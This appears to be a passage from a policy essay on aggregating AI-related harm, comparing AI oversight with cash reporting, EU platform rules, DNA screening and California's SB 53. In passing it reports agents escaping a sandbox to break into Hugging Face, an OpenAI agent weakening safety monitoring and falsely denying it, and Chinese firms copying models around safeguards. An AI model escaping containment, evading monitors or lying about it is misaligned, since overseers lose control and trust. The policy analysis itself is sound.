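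The copying is a problem for export controls, which are supposed to limit China's access to advanced AI and now do so in considerable detail for chips, even if it could also be called a commercial dispute. The victims are large companies, the copying breaks their terms of service, and fraud law already covers stolen credit cards and false identities. Anthropic also benefits if governments treat its competitors' behaviour as a security threat. These are good reasons for caution about the scale of the danger.

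### Which controls count queries

None of the controls described here has a limit on the number of queries.

| Control | What it measures | Effect on copying through queries |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 chip rule | Performance of each chip and total shipments | No direct effect |
| Diffusion Rule's entry for weights | Computing power used in training | None, because the weights stay where they are |
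| June 2026 order | Whether a user is a foreign person | Required a licence for even one query, but only to Fable or Mythos |
| November 2026 rule | Computing power that data centres supply to certain companies | Probably none when a company buys answers, not computing time |
| Remote Access Security Act, not yet law | Whether the use could pose a serious risk | Could allow a limit on queries, but does not set one |

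The June order was by far the strictest of these, but it did not cover Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7, the two older models that Alibaba was copying in the largest campaign. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, but gave up because of Anthropic's safeguards and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. A rule aimed only at the most capable models may therefore push copiers towards slightly weaker ones.

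Export regulators could in principle set a limit on queries as they did for chips. Let q(a) be the number of queries from account a, and let K be all the accounts that one organisation controls. The relevant total is

Q(K) = Σ q(a), summed over every a in K.

A limit on each q(a) would not limit Q(K), because the organisation could open more accounts. A limit on Q(K) would work only if the AI company knew which accounts belonged to K. An end-use control depends on the same information about the buyer, which fake accounts are meant to hide. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them, and it can require some users to prove their identity.

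Even if regulators knew exactly who every customer was, they would struggle to choose a usage limit. A software company with 10,000 programmers whose agents each sent 300 requests a day would match Alibaba's peak of 3 million. Yet Anthropic says its experiments produced large gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. A limit low enough to prevent copying would probably catch many legitimate businesses, unless regulators also considered what the customer was doing with the answers.

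Some copiers do not need to query the model themselves. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediary services between users and the model. Even a complete count of SenseTime's own queries would have missed those conversations, because other customers had sent the requests.

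## Rules and monitoring that count across transactions

A single $4,000 cash deposit gives a bank clerk in the United States no reason for suspicion, but if the same customer has already deposited $4,000 at each of two other branches that day, the bank must report the total to the government. Regulators of online platforms and DNA manufacturers also look beyond single transactions, though they add up very different things. AI companies have adopted some of the same methods, mostly by choice.

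### Cash over $10,000

The US Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972. It told banks to add up related transactions only in 1987, because some customers were splitting theirs to avoid a report, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress. Under the current rule, which eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* reproduces, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person. Let x₁ to xₙ be the amounts that this person pays in on one business day, at any of the bank's domestic branches. The bank must file a report if

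x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ > $10,000.

The bank totals withdrawals separately from deposits and counts weekend deposits towards the next business day. It must also establish who the customer is. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of a manual for bank examiners, says the report must include details such as a driving licence number, and that a clerk may not just write "known customer".

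Because each day's deposits are added up separately, a shopkeeper who deposits $6,000 on Monday and $6,000 on Tuesday does not trigger a report. This is legal if the deposits are just each day's takings, but choosing the amounts to avoid a report is a crime, even if the money came from honest sales. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids causing a bank to fail to file a report, or trying to, in order to evade the rules. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. According to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, it rises to ten if the offender was also breaking another law, or if the splitting was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months. Banks must separately report suspicious transactions, including amounts that seem chosen to stay just under the threshold.

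Financial institutions filed about 167 million reports under this system between 2014 and 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through the government's main database. Yet nearly all the agencies with direct access told GAO that they used the reports and considered them important. Both findings can be true because investigators search the database for particular suspects, and most people who handle a lot of cash never become suspects.

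Inflation accounts for much of the volume of reports. A threshold that had kept up with prices since 1972 would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and GAO calculates that it would have cut the number of reports each year by at least 90%. A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, would raise the threshold to $30,000 and update it every five years. In July 2026, lawmakers of both parties pressed the head of FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, to raise the threshold (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*).

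It can be hard for banks to tell which cash transactions to add together. The person at the counter may be an employee or relative of the account holder, and the bank may have no record of them. Any small deposit could also be the first of several. Some banks therefore record who is making every cash transaction, and others start at a low amount such as $500. Three large banks that GAO interviewed record nothing about that person when the transaction is below $10,000. It can also be unclear whether to combine transactions by businesses with the same owner. FinCEN issued a ruling on someone who owned three incorporated businesses with separate tax numbers and accounts, but regularly used one company's money to pay the others' expenses.

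Banks can also group too many transactions into one report. One large bank told GAO about reports that listed more than 750 parties, which it had to divide by region. Investigators said that such reports sometimes combine unrelated transactions, which makes it harder to trace the money.

### Online services with 45 million users

The EU's rules for online platforms use a threshold based on users instead of money. The *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and again before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment covers both how a service is designed and how people use it. These duties apply once a service averages 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. They apply regardless of how risky any single use is, so Wikipedia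 has them too.

ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to fall under the stricter rules of the Digital Services Act, according to Schumacher's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (2026). On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT would count as a very large online search engine and would have until January 2027 to comply. ChatGPT had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold, according to a European Commission list updated in November. The law firm Slaughter and May counts 28 designated services in its commentary, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

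For a popular chatbot, the Digital Services Act addresses accumulated harm better than anything in the AI Act's high-risk test. The risks it lists include serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being. If a chatbot seriously harms five of its users a day, the company has to consider the total effect, even if each conversation looks safe. Reaching 45 million users is enough by itself to trigger this duty, whereas the user counts in Annex XIII of the AI Act are only part of an overall assessment.

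It is unclear how far the duties extend, because the Commission had not published its decision on ChatGPT by early November. OpenAI could argue that rules for search engines do not cover conversations in which a person confides in the chatbot, since that person is not searching for anything. The rules probably do not cover agents that work inside companies. A coding agent is neither a search engine nor a place where users publish things, so its provider would have no duties under this part of the law even if the agent had 100 million users.

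The Commission mostly relies on user figures from the companies themselves, and these vary with what is counted. LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users, barely over the threshold, and 132.5 million visits from people who aren't logged in. The fashion retailer Zalando reports 74.5 million users for its whole shop but only 26.8 million for content from other sellers, so its status depends on which figure is used. A service can also lose its designation, as the adult site Stripchat did in May 2025.

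There is little evidence yet of what the yearly assessments achieve. Companies including TikTok, Amazon and Meta published their first ones in late 2024, and regulators spent the following year looking for the most prominent and recurrent risks, as Scott (2025) describes in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) criticises the resulting joint report for summarising what companies had written instead of examining it. The Commission has also fined X €120 million, Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million under the Act, with the AliExpress fine coming more than three years after the company's designation. These fines show that the Commission found breaches, but they don't show whether the assessments have made anyone safer.

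### Orders for synthetic DNA

A customer could order a dangerous DNA sequence from a supplier in parts that each look harmless. A 2024 US framework asked suppliers to check whether one customer's orders, placed together or over time, could combine into something dangerous, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. To do this, the supplier has to work out what the pieces could form and compare the result with a list of known dangers, not just add up quantities.

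The White House replaced that framework on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that a government institute has tested, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027, so there are no results yet.

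Privately funded laboratories can still buy from anyone, so suppliers that screen carefully have to compete with others that save money by not screening. Major American suppliers have endorsed a law requiring screening across the whole market. The policy brief *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) also finds industry support for compulsory screening, and suggests that suppliers abroad might adopt it to keep their access to American customers.

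Each supplier sees only its own orders. ARI (2026) describes a bill that would require suppliers to detect orders split between several companies, using methods that protect customers' privacy. Congress has not passed it.

### Four requirements

All these rules depend on four things: a quantity to add up or a pattern to detect, an identity that lasts from one transaction to the next, someone who sees all the transactions, and a duty to act on the result. The cap on AI chip shipments to China largely meets these conditions, because manufacturers know how many chips they have sold and to which country, but AI use mostly does not.

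| | What is added up | Whose total it is | Who can see it | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cash reporting | Dollars in one business day | A person or business | One bank, including all its branches | A report to the Treasury |
| Digital Services Act | Monthly users in the EU | An online service | The company that runs it | Yearly assessments and steps to reduce the risks |
| DNA screening | Sequences that could be combined | A customer | One supplier | A report on flagged orders |
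| AI use in 2026 | No agreed unit | Usually an account | One provider, if the model runs on its servers | Mostly whatever company policy requires |

### The missing unit

A bank can add up transactions across its branches in dollars, but AI companies have no comparable unit of use. A single request may be a spelling question to a chatbot or a task that takes an office agent several hundred steps. The amount of text is also a poor measure of risk, since a ten-line script may do more harm than the translation of a long novel. Counting users would miss most of what agents do. The 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing before the Hugging Face break-in might have counted as one user or none.

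A fixed limit would also go out of date. Inflation has made the cash threshold stricter, because $10,000 buys about a seventh of what it did in 1972. A limit on AI requests would allow more damage as models improved, and more ordinary workers would exceed it as they gave agents more of their work.

Anthropic's risk score for malicious accounts is meant to be more useful than a measure of volume. Security analysts often estimate the risk of an attack by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any of them is zero. Guru and colleagues add their three components instead. Multiplication would give a score of zero to a beginner who accidentally produced dangerous self-spreading software, because the beginner meant no harm, and to a criminal who had built working malware but had not yet attacked anyone.

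Adding keeps such cases visible, but the resulting score is not a unit like the dollar. It shows how much attention an account deserves, not how likely an attack is to succeed, and two accounts scoring 50 are not together as dangerous as one scoring 100. A regulator could compare results across companies only if they all scored accounts the same way.

### How much a pattern proves

Even with a good measure, a company that looks for patterns will flag many innocent people. In the following illustration, 1 account in 10,000 is malicious, and each of five behaviours is three times as common among malicious accounts as among innocent ones. If the behaviours occur independently within each group, the probability that an account with k of these behaviours is malicious, considering only the ones it has, is

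3ᵏ / (3ᵏ + 9,999).

One behaviour raises the probability that an account is malicious from 0.01% to about 0.03%, and all five together raise it to about 2.4%. The malicious share of flagged accounts is therefore about 80 times as high when a flag requires all five behaviours as when it requires only one, but about 41 of every 42 accounts flagged for all five are still innocent.

The absolute numbers depend on how common the behaviours are. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 1,000 of them malicious, and each behaviour appears in 60% of malicious accounts and 20% of innocent ones.

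| Accounts flagged | Malicious | Innocent | Share that is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| With all five behaviours | 78 | 3,200 | 2.4% |
| With at least four | 337 | 67,193 | 0.5% |

If each review took half an hour, one employee could check the accounts that show all five behaviours in about a year. A large company could afford that, whereas banning the accounts automatically would punish thousands of innocent customers. But this stricter test also misses 922 of the 1,000 malicious accounts. The looser test finds four times as many, but reviewing the accounts it flags would take about 20 times the staff.

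Real behaviours are unlikely to be independent. Professional security testers may show all five for a single reason, and if the five always appeared together in both groups, seeing all of them would be no stronger evidence than seeing one. The 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied can't be used to determine how informative real patterns are, because Anthropic had already banned all of them. Calculating the share of false alarms would also require knowing how often innocent users behave in the same ways.

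### Monitoring accounts and verifying customers

Pattern analysis within one company is the best-developed of the AI methods. Anthropic's score combines what an account does in the chatbot, in Claude Code and through a direct connection to the model, much as a bank combines a customer's activity across branches. After the study, the company expanded its detectors to cover the techniques associated with high scores. It is also working on ways to recognise an agent that carries out a multistep attack by itself. Companies mainly report bans and disrupted campaigns from such monitoring, which don't show what proportion of malicious users they find.

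Customer verification can help some of the innocent people whom pattern analysis flags. Guru and colleagues explain that Anthropic's most capable models automatically block clearly prohibited uses, such as developing ransomware. For work that both attackers and defenders do, the company's Cyber Verification Program lets defenders keep using the models. A security tester can thus explain the work to the company once instead of repeatedly being mistaken for an attacker.

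Suppose the company then asks the owners of all 3,278 accounts with five behaviours to verify who they are and what they are doing. If the check clears 95% of the innocent owners and wrongly clears 20% of the malicious ones, 160 innocent and 62 malicious accounts remain, which raises the malicious share from 2.4% to 28%. This large improvement depends on how hard the check is to deceive, and there do not seem to be public figures on how well Anthropic's programme performs.

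Most AI customers do not go through identity checks like a bank's, which is why Anthropic could not limit its June 2026 shutdown to foreign users. The cash rules illustrate how such checks reduce privacy. To notice three deposits of $4,000, a bank has to record the first one before it knows there will be others. Similarly, an AI company that wanted to connect harmless-looking tasks would have to keep records about people who never do anything wrong. Those records could be far more revealing than a list of deposits, because users tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and suicidal thoughts. Keeping the records longer would also increase the amount of information that a thief could steal or a government could demand.

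Some kinds of counting avoid this problem. A company can measure how often its chatbot misleads people by examining a sample of conversations without learning anyone's name, as Sharma and colleagues did. Counting under the Digital Services Act also requires only the number of users. Lasting identities matter mainly for assembled harm, where someone has to establish that the same person made several requests. A sensible compromise would be to check identities only for sensitive work, such as finding weaknesses in other people's software, though this would do little about dangerous projects made up entirely of office work.

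### Identifiers for agents

An account identifies a customer to an AI company, but not to the websites that the customer's agent visits. An agent identifier would be a label the agent shows to every service it uses. A website could trace the label to a provider, and the provider could trace it to a customer. Car number plates work similarly, since a witness can note the number but can't look up the owner.

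With such labels, a shop could count how often one customer's agents had tried to buy up its stock, even if each agent bought only a little. A website could block an agent that caused trouble and tell its provider. The AI Act requires that people be told they are dealing with a machine, but not whose machine it is. None of the laws described in earlier sections requires such an identifier, and the main AI companies do not seem to share one.

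In the 2026 incidents, a label identifying the agents could have led Hugging Face and the Australian government to OpenAI much sooner. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from their sandbox, and a label attached there might not have gone with them. Labels would probably work best for agents that are doing roughly what their owners intended.

### Several providers and models run privately

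A bank adds up cash transactions only at its own branches, and an AI company likewise sees only the activity on its own systems. OpenAI publishes its misuse cases partly to help others in the industry recognise similar ones, and Guru and colleagues say Anthropic regularly shares technical evidence and findings with partners in government and industry.

This helps a company recognise a technique that another has already seen, but it does not give anyone the total for a customer who uses three providers. American financial law goes further, at least on paper. GAO notes that since a 2020 reform, the law's stated purposes have included a framework for sharing information among financial institutions, regulators and law enforcement. FinCEN also keeps all banks' reports in one database, though it does not include deposits that nobody had to report.

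AI companies could borrow privacy-preserving matching from the DNA bill. Each company would turn certain records into codes, and a shared system would reveal only the codes that matched. This could work for exact items, such as a payment card or a malicious file that appears at two providers. It would work less well for tasks, since a request to translate a letter and a request to sort a spreadsheet share no text even if they are part of the same fraud. DNA suppliers can at least test whether two pieces fit together to form a sequence on a list, but no comparable list exists for everything people might do with a combination of office tasks. Competitors who pooled customer records would also have to comply with privacy and competition law.

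Models that people run on their own computers are even harder to monitor, because no provider sees the requests. The surveillance platform in Mali runs on such models, so even perfect cooperation between AI companies would not reveal how officials use it. DNA regulators have a similar problem with benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA inside a laboratory. The new US policy requires these machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

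Doing the same for AI would be difficult. A synthesizer is specialised equipment whose manufacturer can build in the check, whereas an open-weight model runs on many general-purpose computers, and people already have copies without the check. Regulators could still count computing power at large data centres, as the US rule of November 2026 does for certain foreign companies. They would learn how much computing a customer had used, but very little about what it was for.

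### A duty to act

An AI company that notices a dangerous pattern can usually decide for itself what to do. The main exception is the EU's Code of Practice, which requires incident reports to include patterns of near misses. This is close to a bank's duty to report the total of several transactions. The requirement has produced few public results so far, and in November 2026 the Commission was still asking for basic counts of incidents.

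Banks' experience suggests that regulators should decide early what they need to know. The cash form that banks file has 57 fields, and GAO estimates that about 60% of law enforcement agencies rarely or never use the gender field and about 75% rarely or never use the industry codes, while 94% use account numbers at least occasionally. If every AI company filled in the same short incident form in the same way, the AI Office could add up the answers. The form might cover which model was involved, which tools it could use, what it did and how many similar attempts the company had seen.

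Reporting every suspicious account would be a mistake. In the illustration, even under the strict test, companies would report about 41 innocent people for each malicious one, and the EU's AI safety unit is small. Requiring companies to investigate first, and to report only the cases that still look dangerous, would protect more people's privacy and give officials fewer reports to review. But companies would then decide which cases officials see, so somebody would have to audit a sample of the dismissed cases.

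Legislators would also need a way to tell whether the duty was working. GAO found that FinCEN had no performance goals or measures specific to cash reports more than 50 years after the first ones, although it already collected data on how many reports agencies opened.

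## Whether to regulate uses, models or developers

Advocates of each kind of AI rule tend to judge it by the dangers it handles best. People who want governments to regulate uses write mostly about fraud and discrimination, while those who prefer to regulate models or their developers write about weapons, hacking and loss of control. Accumulated and assembled harm are a fairer test of all three approaches, because none of these advocates built a case around them.

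### The case for regulating uses

Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes people who injure others with hammers, but legislators have no separate regime for how companies make hammers. He says governments also left the basic protocols of the internet, the web and email unregulated, and held people responsible for using them to break the law. Perault works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, and he worries most about how rules on models would affect small companies, which can't assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance as a large developer can.

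The history is less uniform than this suggests. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that US drug law applies to individual products. Also, unlike a hammer, an AI agent may take steps that its user never asked for.

Perault mainly wants governments to enforce existing laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection against whoever breaks them. Despite the title of his essay, he does not want a list of high-risk uses like the EU's. He accepts that enforcement would take money, because prosecutors may need technical training and agencies may need better ways to share information.

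Dean Ball had already called this approach "conduct-level regulation" in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a Hyperdimensional newsletter post published the day OpenAI released that model in May 2024. His example is the AI Act's ban on systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety purposes. A teacher may lawfully judge from a pupil's face that the pupil is upset, but might break the law by pointing a phone at the pupil and asking ChatGPT. A conduct-based law would treat both cases alike and apply only if the teacher did something wrong with the answer.

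Wang and colleagues defend use-based rules on different grounds. Three of the four work at universities and one at Microsoft, which has its own interest in how governments treat models. They argue that a rule needs a common goal. Legislators can write one set of safeguards for software that ranks job applicants, borrowers or tenants because these uses raise similar concerns about fairness and explanation. The uses of a general-purpose model, they say, share little except technical properties such as computing power, which are poor proxies for most harms. They therefore recommend that regulators target use cases and impacts, and use technical proxies sparingly.

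They also want regulators to consider the whole "risk chain" behind a harmful use, including constraints that have nothing to do with AI. DNA screening is one such constraint. A supplier that refuses to make a dangerous sequence protects the public whether the customer designed it with a leading model, an open-weight model or a textbook. So for some dangers, a rule can reduce the risk from a model's abilities without regulating the model.

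Agents that cause harm without a malicious user, as at Hugging Face, are harder to regulate. California's lawsuit relies on existing law, as Perault recommends, but the state filed it four months after the break-in.

### The case for regulating models

Supporters of regulating models point to how many uses a model can have. A speaker in a Canadian parliamentary transcript on openparliament.ca argues that nobody can count everything people might do with ChatGPT, which could help with health care one day and space exploration the next. Regulating each use, the speaker says, would be "whac-a-mole". The speaker limits the argument to the more extreme risks, which they say "irreducibly, come from the model".

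The argument for regulating models fits hacking well. If customers put one model to 1,000 uses, a regulator who tests the model can ask once whether the agent might break into a network, while a regulator who assesses uses has to ask 1,000 times. OpenAI's spreadsheet case supports this argument.

Testing a model once is not enough, because its tools and surroundings affect what it can do. An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that anyone certifying a system before release would have to foresee every tool it might use, including tools that do not exist yet, and every context in which it might operate. The essay proposes continuous evaluation in real use, similar to how governments oversee drivers and doctors. The EU's Code of Practice partly meets this objection by requiring providers to keep monitoring models after release.

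*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) objects that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device, such as a computer or a pen, will never cause harm. If the law demanded that guarantee for AI models, companies could comply only by keeping the models to themselves and offering the public a narrow service. The essay warns that the effects might be impossible to undo.

The EU's rules for models require developers to keep risk acceptable, which is much less than guaranteeing safety. The objection is still strong for open-weight models, because a company that can neither monitor nor recall a model has to be more certain it is safe before publishing it. Companies might therefore never release some models that would have done far more good than harm.

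Ball and Ramakrishnan focus on how a law determines which models to cover. The usual criterion is computing power, which they show is hard to measure. Developers often restart failed training runs from an earlier point, so lawmakers have to decide whether the wasted computing counts. They also have to decide how to treat computing used to generate training data, and models that keep learning after release. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be covered in one state but not another, and developers could arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

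A law could instead apply to any model with a dangerous property, such as a tendency to deceive people. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would discourage companies from testing for such properties, because a developer would take on new duties only if it ran the test and found one.

Definitions have caused trouble in practice too. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it reported the Medicare breach to the EU's AI Office. The institute thinks the uncertain scope of the reporting duty may partly explain this.

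### The case for regulating developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should cover frontier AI companies, of which they count five to ten in the United States. They argue that AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, because developers keep changing and running their products after sale. A drug seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one by one. A bank's products can suddenly become risky if its internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank itself.

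Some of the risks have little to do with any one model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that a developer relies on for safety. A developer might run dozens or hundreds of models together, each too small for a computing threshold to cover. A rule that applies to the developer can deal with all of these risks.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also explain why users are badly placed to control such risks. A tendency to deceive arises in training. The customer who later buys the model has little chance of detecting it and may even be the one deceived.

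The Hugging Face case suits regulation of developers well. OpenAI would have been covered whatever the test's purpose and whether or not it meant to sell the prototype, so a regulator could have imposed security duties on the company without classifying any particular agent.

Gardhouse and colleagues warn that laws limited to large developers may miss highly capable agents that smaller organisations build or run. Ball and Ramakrishnan see the high threshold as a benefit because it spares start-ups and lets officials concentrate on a few firms. They expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the list of leading models. That is probably right, but the danger may not be confined to those companies. As training becomes cheaper, a firm spending far less than $1 billion a year may be able to build a model as capable as today's best.

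The paper came out in July 2025, before Ball joined OpenAI, which such a law would regulate. It proposes which companies to cover but leaves open how strict their duties should be.

### What California's law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is a useful test of developer-based regulation because it has been law since September 2025. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

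SB 53 is only partly developer-based. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier model" is a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a "large frontier developer" is a company that trains one and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up that spent $2 billion on training but earned nothing would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test but would not count as large in California unless its affiliates had enough revenue.

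A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. These duties concern its frontier models, so a small but capable model like o1-mini would probably still fall outside them. Developers may report incidents involving smaller models, but they don't have to.

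The law answers some of Ball and Ramakrishnan's questions about how to measure computing. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, but the definition does not mention failed runs or computing used to generate training data.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, explains the thinking behind the law. Policymakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check it. By this account, the law mainly produces information that will help legislators write better laws later.

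### Harm from a single incident

The information that companies must collect depends on the law's definition of catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model:

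- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Let hᵢ be the number of people killed or seriously injured in incident i, and Dᵢ the property damage. The size test is

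hᵢ > 50 or Dᵢ > $1 billion, for at least one i.

An agent that shut down a hospital network and caused 60 deaths in a night would meet the law's threshold. The chatbot that seriously harms five people a day would not, because hᵢ is 1 in each case and the law has no test for the sum of the hᵢ. Over a year that sum is 1,825, more than 36 times the threshold.

Fraud shows the effect of the wording more clearly, because theft by false pretence is on the list of conduct. Suppose unsupervised agents commit 10,000 frauds that cost $150,000 each. The losses total $1.5 billion, but no single fraud comes close to $1 billion. The law does not define "incident", so a prosecutor could argue that the frauds were a single incident because one faulty model caused them all.

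The drafting history makes that argument harder. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier version of the bill, which covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Ten thousand related frauds fit "course of conduct" quite well, and an extortion campaign against 17 organisations could have been a "scheme". Legislators later widened the law by lowering the threshold for people harmed from 100 to 50, but they dropped the words that would have let officials add related harms together. A court might infer that they meant to leave such harms out.

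Restoring the words would help with repeated fraud but not with most accumulated harm. A chatbot that flatters distressed users does not help with a weapon, commit one of the listed acts or escape anyone's control, and neither do 20 employers' copies of the same hiring model. To cover these cases, legislators would have to change the list of conduct as well as how the law counts harm.

Every year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk, so the law could keep up with changes in the industry and still never cover accumulated harm.

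With a narrow definition, companies can tell roughly what they have to assess, and a small state office will not receive thousands of reports about minor errors. But if the law exists to gather evidence, the definition largely determines what legislators will learn. In a few years, they may have good information about sudden disasters but very little about harm that spreads across millions of users.

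### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count

California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most categories require that someone has been hurt or that a catastrophic risk has materialised. Nobody was injured in the break-in, and there is no sign that the damage approached $1 billion.

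One category requires no injury. It covers a frontier model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The OpenAI agent that weakened safety monitoring and then falsely denied it looks closer to this than the Hugging Face agents do. Deciding whether it demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk takes judgement, and the company decides first.

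The law did apply to OpenAI before the attack in one respect, because a large developer's framework must describe how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including those that arise when a model circumvents oversight. California's law has no direct equivalent of the EU's exclusion for research. But the size test also applies to risks from internal use, so a company could reasonably conclude that a break-in at one other firm was not a catastrophe and leave it out of the assessment.

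In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would have covered the Hugging Face case but would do nothing about accumulated harm. A company facing an investigation also has an obvious interest in proposing its own remedy. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho's outlet that the governor should have chosen the earlier bill.

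The state has since gone further than OpenAI asked. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced a report on 18 November that recommends state safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing during training, development and deployment, and wider incident reporting. The report also recommends letting the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, and capping the use of AI to design its own successors. These recommendations are not law, but the governor has signed two related bills, one on independent organisations that verify AI safety and one that creates a register of AI auditors. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that this year's legislative session is over, so the larger changes will probably have to wait for the next one.

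### What each approach costs harmless users

The economist Samuel Hammond argues that rules on uses of AI often end up broader than rules on the technology, and gives the EU AI Act as an example. Use-based rules seem like the lightest option because they leave the technology alone, but they require a regulator to consider what everyone does with AI, not just the handful of laboratories that build frontier models.

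A law that costs each company less can cost more in total. In an invented example, a law on hiring software costs 200,000 employers $2,000 each in paperwork, or $400 million in total. A law on frontier models costs ten developers $10 million each, which is 5,000 times as much as each employer pays but only $100 million in total. The comparison leaves out what each law prevents, and the developers would probably pass some of their costs on to customers.

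Ball and Ramakrishnan make a similar complaint about the Texas bill, which would have required ordinary businesses to answer technical questions about AI systems that even experts might find hard. They expect that some businesses would have given up on AI, and that others would have left decisions about it to senior managers instead of letting employees experiment. They say legislators have proposed the bill's basic framework in at least a dozen states.

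In his reply on Hyperdimensional, Ball accused Hammond of confusing use with conduct. A law against fraud applies to everyone, but it requires no paperwork from people who don't commit it. A commenter who appears to be Hammond replied under the post that the emotion-recognition ban illustrates his point about how broad use-based law can be. The commenter agreed that conduct-based law would be better than the EU's approach, but said this is no argument against using computing power to identify the laboratories that need oversight.

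Conduct-based law burdens harmless users very little but takes effect late. Use-based law can take effect earlier, but its burden on harmless users depends on how broadly legislators define a use. A narrow list that covers software for ranking job applicants affects almost no one else, whereas a definition as loose as the Texas bill's affects many other users.

Rules on models can also harm people whose own work is safe, because a decision about a model affects everyone who uses it. For example, the June 2026 export order led Anthropic to switch off two models for customers worldwide.

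### The three kinds of rule compared

The table assumes that legislators draft each rule well and that companies mostly comply.

| | Deployment-based rule | Capability-based rule | Developer-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated harm | Misses it if each use is below the threshold | Can cover the total for one model | Can cover the total for one company, though SB 53 does not |
| Assembled harm | Catches it only if someone assesses the actual use as a whole | Can require the provider to look for patterns in how people use a model | Can require the same across all of a company's products, but not across companies |
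| Agent incidents in testing | Usually misses them, because tests are rarely a listed use | Covers them if duties start before release and include prototypes | Covers them at large companies, if the definition of an incident is wide enough |
| Open-weight models | Still binds businesses that use them openly | Works before release, with little control afterwards | Works before release at large companies, but misses small ones |
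| Cost for harmless uses | Falls on many users if the list is broad, few if it is narrow | Falls on developers first, and may keep some open models off the market | Falls on a few large companies first |

Deployment-based rules handle open-weight models better than their other results might suggest. Under them, a bank that downloads a model to assess borrowers has the same duties as one that rents a model from OpenAI, and the regulator can find the bank. Someone who downloads a model to attack networks will ignore those duties, but the developer can do little about that person after release either.

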